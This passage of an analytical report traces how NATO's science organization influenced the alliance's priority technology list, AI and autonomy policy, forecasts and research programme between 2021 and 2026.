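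Most of the visible change in AI and autonomy up to January 2021 came from relabelling. The panels had chosen these subjects before ministers did, and the clearest examples of new projects grew out of existing teams. The roadmap could still have protected such work by helping national representatives justify its cost at home, but the STO's lists of projects would not show this.

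## How the list and the science bodies' role changed, 2021 to 2026

### The strategy of February 2021

In February 2021, defence ministers endorsed "Foster and Protect", a strategy for carrying out the roadmap. It kept the roadmap's seven technologies. "Foster" means helping members develop and adopt technologies with both civilian and military uses. "Protect" means defending against hostile use of these technologies and shielding the alliance's researchers and companies from interference. NATO still calls Foster and Protect its overarching strategy on the subject.

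The STO's table-top exercise took place in the same month, so it can hardly have shaped the text that ministers endorsed. The STO's recorded work under the strategy began in March with requests from the Deputy Permanent Representatives Committee, where the deputies of the nations' ambassadors oversee NATO's innovation policy. The committee asked for a review of the STO's research on autonomy and quantum technologies, a report on "weak signals" (faint early signs that a technology may become important), and a contribution to an overview of science in rival states. According to NATO STO, the last two requests took the most work, and the Chief Scientist's office brought in national experts, academics and NATO's communications agency. The office planned to deliver a final report to the committee in early 2022.

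AI was not among the requests. The committee may have felt it already had enough advice on AI, and the STO was no longer the only scientific adviser at headquarters. In July 2020 Stoltenberg had set up an advisory group of twelve outside experts from companies and universities. By September the group had recommended technologies for NATO to prioritize.

The committee's request about weak signals probably had the longest-lasting effect. By 2022 the Chief Scientist's office and the communications agency had built an AI tool to look for patterns in millions of scientific articles, and in 2023 the STB agreed to a British-led effort on weak signals. NATO STO had said that the 2021 work would be the foundation for a permanent forecasting capability, which is consistent with the request having had this effect but doesn't directly link the tool to it.

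### Policy on AI and autonomy

Ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021. It commits members to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Neither NATO's account of the strategy nor the STO's account of the advice it gave that year mentions any STO contribution to the strategy. The STO's panels were studying human control and explainable systems at the time, but these concerns were common well outside the STO.

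The STO's main studies of AI came afterwards. In 2022, the Chief Scientist published a review of the organization's AI research, and the STO carried out its von Kármán Horizon Scan on AI. For the scan, experts from nine member and partner countries worked through case studies such as missile defence, drone swarms and cyber defence. According to the STO, they recommended that NATO consider managing data and AI coherently from development through purchase to use, so that people remain accountable. They also warned that AI systems can be brittle and biased. The experts started from NATO's principles, so in this case the policy influenced the research.

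They later presented their findings to the Data and AI Review Board, which ministers had created in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. In July 2024 NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy that takes account of generative AI. By then the scan had been available for about a year and the board had heard its findings, so it may well have informed the revision, though NATO doesn't say that it did.

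The case for the STO's influence is slightly stronger on autonomy. In October 2022, ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan, meant to coordinate NATO's work on developing autonomous systems and protecting against them, in line with international law. The committee had requested the STO's review of autonomy research nineteen months earlier, and the Chief Scientist published a report on autonomous technologies in 2022. This sequence is consistent with STO influence, but no public document credits the STO with contributing to the plan. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco et al., 2023), the STO's third public forecast, mentions both the plan and the Chief Scientist's report without connecting them.

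NATO STO says that its maritime centre wrote a quantum strategy and shared it with members to inform NATO's own, which foreign ministers approved in November 2023. The STO evidently reports such contributions when it has made them, so its silence about any role in the AI strategies and the autonomy plan is modest evidence that its part in them was small.

### Three additions and a removal

NATO has changed the list twice since 2019, both times through an annual report on innovation that defence ministers endorsed. The table shows the changes alongside the STO's own lists.

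| Change to the ministers' list | STO workshops, 2018 | STO forecast, 2020 | STO forecast, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel materials and manufacturing, added February 2022 | Manufacturing | Own chapter | Own chapter |
| Energy and propulsion, added February 2022 | Energy | No chapter | Own chapter |
| Next-generation communications networks, added February 2023 | Assured connectivity | Within data | Within data |
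| Data, removed February 2023 | Perhaps within computing superiority | Own chapter | Own chapter |

Reding and colleagues attribute the two additions of 2022 to the leaders' summit in Madrid that June, but according to NATO's timeline, ministers agreed to them in February. Leaders probably confirmed what ministers had already decided, as they did with the roadmap in 2019.

All three additions match subjects that the STO's workshops had named in 2018 and that ministers had then left out. The strongest match is materials. NATO STO's 2020 forecast, *Science & Technology Trends*, has an appendix called "Novel Materials and Manufacturing", and two years later ministers added an area with exactly that name. Whoever drafted the change had very likely seen the STO's report.

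Even if the wording came from the STO, the idea may not have. ACT had helped with the workshops, and its own earlier survey had also named materials and energy. Stoltenberg's outside advisers had recommended priorities too. The workshops' ten headings were so broad that almost any new military technology would fit under one of them, so a match is weaker evidence of the STO's influence than it seems.

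The STO's record is also mixed. It followed ministers on energy, which had no chapter in its 2020 forecast but had one in the 2023 edition. In that edition, Reding and colleagues also added electronics and electromagnetics on their own initiative, an area that includes directed-energy weapons such as lasers. NATO mentioned the area at the report's launch in March 2023, but ministers have not adopted it. In November 2026 NATO still counted nine priority areas, and none of the changes it records since 2019 adds electronics.

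NATO removed data from the list because it had become part of other work, such as the alliance's digital transformation, and no longer needed its own entry. Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, says data was "seen as mature". These reasons differ slightly, because an organization can make a subject routine long before the technology stops changing. The 2023 forecast, published a month after the removal, still treated data as one of the ministers' technologies, so the decision probably didn't originate with the forecast's authors.

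### The forecasts of 2023 and 2025

For the 2023 forecast, the STO asked its network of about 5,000 scientists how much each field would matter, when it would matter, and how ready it was. Readiness was rated on a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to systems proven in use. The experts put applications of AI at step 5 or 6, roughly the stage of testing components and prototypes in realistic conditions, with a horizon of 2025 to 2030. They put advanced AI and close cooperation between people and machines at step 3 or 4, with a horizon of 2035 or later, but expected the impact of both to be "revolutionary". They rated the impact of every part of autonomy one grade lower, as "high".

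Reding and colleagues were less sure about AI than these ratings suggest. They thought an "AI winter", a period of lost interest and investment, was possible within five to ten years. They were also still struggling to separate AI from autonomy. Their definition of AI includes "some degree of autonomy", and they write that nobody agrees on what autonomy is.

The STO had organized its forecasts by technology since the roadmap, but the next one, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, described six broad trends instead, including competition between states, declining public trust and the unequal division of resources. One trend covered AI and quantum technology, the two fields where the STO expected the fiercest competition. The STO no longer mentioned an AI winter, and reported that the use of AI had surged within the previous year.

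NATO STO does not give autonomy a trend of its own. It explains that autonomy's effects are as wide-ranging as those of AI and quantum technology, but that these two are "less predictable and more disruptive" in the long term. The forecast was about where surprises might come from over twenty years, and by 2025 the war in Ukraine had made drones an urgent problem and therefore less of a surprise. This is compatible with the plan NATO's leaders announced in July 2026 to invest more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones and to increase the number of drone operators fivefold by the end of 2027.

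### The list and the research programme

The STO's 2024 programme lists its 343 activities by panel, no longer by the ministers' technologies. It still mentions the nine technologies, but as one source of guidance alongside a new programme strategy and the STB's 2017 priorities. The STO dates the update of those priorities to 2024, three years late, and describes the same structure as before.

The share of activities under the ministers' technologies can therefore no longer be counted, as it could be for 2021. Other figures are poor substitutes. NATO STO's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (2022 Highlights Report)* gives 27 activities focused mainly on AI, about half the number on the 2021 AI list. The panels almost certainly hadn't abandoned half their AI work in under two years, since the 2021 list was very inclusive and the later figure covers only projects with AI at their centre.

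In March 2022 the board launched "Challenges", a new way to steer research in which a nation volunteers to lead work on a subject and produces a set of proposed projects for the panels. This partly makes up for the fact that nobody can order a project to begin, because the lead nation gathers interested countries and gives them time to find money. The board's reasons for the scheme included the growing importance of EDTs and rising national research budgets. Two of the four pilot subjects, hypersonics and quantum technologies, were on the ministers' list. The others were cognitive warfare (attempts to influence how people think) and climate change. The board chose neither AI nor autonomy, presumably because the panels were already doing plenty of work on both.

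The effect is easiest to see in quantum technology. The panels had very little quantum work under way in 2021. By the end of 2023 they were considering more than ten projects from the Challenge, and at the end of 2024 NATO STO counted 31 quantum-related activities. The STO also created a panel for young fields of research, with quantum technology as one of its first two themes. The later count may use a broader definition than the 2021 list, and governments were spending heavily on quantum research anyway. Even so, this is the best evidence that a place on the ministers' list eventually led to new research, although that took more than two years, a decision by the board and nations willing to lead.

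Work continued on AI for military decision-making, which the STO had chosen as a theme in 2017. One task group built a prototype called ANTICIPE, which extracts critical information from reports from every part of a battle to help commanders decide faster. NATO STO describes it as the first AI decision aid to go through a collective defence exercise.

EDTs were one of twelve themes in NATO STO's *STO Highlights* for 2024, alongside others such as climate change and foresight. The label had become quite loose by then, and the EDT chapter also covers verification of nuclear disarmament. The NATO Association of Canada's *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, a commentary on the following year's highlights, treats "AI-driven autonomy" as a single field. It argues that this field and the data systems it needs are advancing quickly but not in step.

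### The science strategy of June 2025

On 5 June 2025, defence ministers endorsed a new science and technology strategy with three goals: to anticipate important fields and invest in them, to protect research from rivals, and to make NATO's many science bodies work together more closely. The 2018 strategy had set out how the STB was to govern NATO's science, but the new one doesn't mention the board.

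The strategy addresses what NATO calls the "S&T Enterprise", a loose federation of committees, commands, agencies and national experts. Within it, the STO is the "focal point of coordination" and gives evidence-based advice. The board governs the STO, so it presumably has to ensure the STO does this, but the strategy gives the board no new power over the rest of the federation. ACT remains responsible for matching research priorities to military needs. The intelligence committees assess the science of rival states, a subject on which the Deputy Permanent Representatives Committee had sought the STO's help in 2021.

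The strategy also doesn't repeat the list of nine technologies. It calls for "comprehensive coverage" of every scientific area relevant to defence, which is nearly the opposite of ministers' choice of seven technologies in 2019. The two aims can coexist, since scientists can watch every field while ministers concentrate on a few. But a panel could use the strategy to justify work on a subject outside the nine.

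### From choosing technologies to adopting them

By 2025 NATO was more worried about how slowly its members bought new technologies than about which ones mattered. The science strategy says that the alliance cannot rely on developing superior technology alone, and that adopting it rapidly would take resources and coordination that NATO does not yet have. Later that June, at The Hague, leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members are to bring new products into their armed forces within 24 months. The plan focuses on faster purchasing, shared testing and greater acceptance of risk.

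NATO had by then built other bodies that suit this purpose better than a research network does:

- The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) runs competitions for companies with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. It chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants in its first round, in 2023, and by March 2024 its network had 182 test centres.
- The NATO Innovation Fund, with €1 billion from 24 member states, invests in start-ups.
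- The Digital Policy Committee leads NATO's work on AI, quantum technologies and communications networks.

The STO has some connection with the newcomers. In 2022, for example, it reported that it was supplying DIANA with ideas. Its formal position has not changed. The *Annual report 2025* of CMRE, the STO's maritime centre, still places the STO directly under the North Atlantic Council, through the Military Committee and the armaments directors. But the Digital Policy Committee, which the STB does not control, leads on AI policy. That committee also oversees a foresight programme with an AI tool for monitoring new digital technologies, and the programme overlaps with the STO's technology watch.

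In July 2026 NATO launched a pilot catalogue of new products that members can consider buying. It is a very different kind of list from the one ministers approved in 2019, with a different timescale. An STO task group can run for three years, so an army could in principle have a new product in service before the scientists studying the field finished their report.
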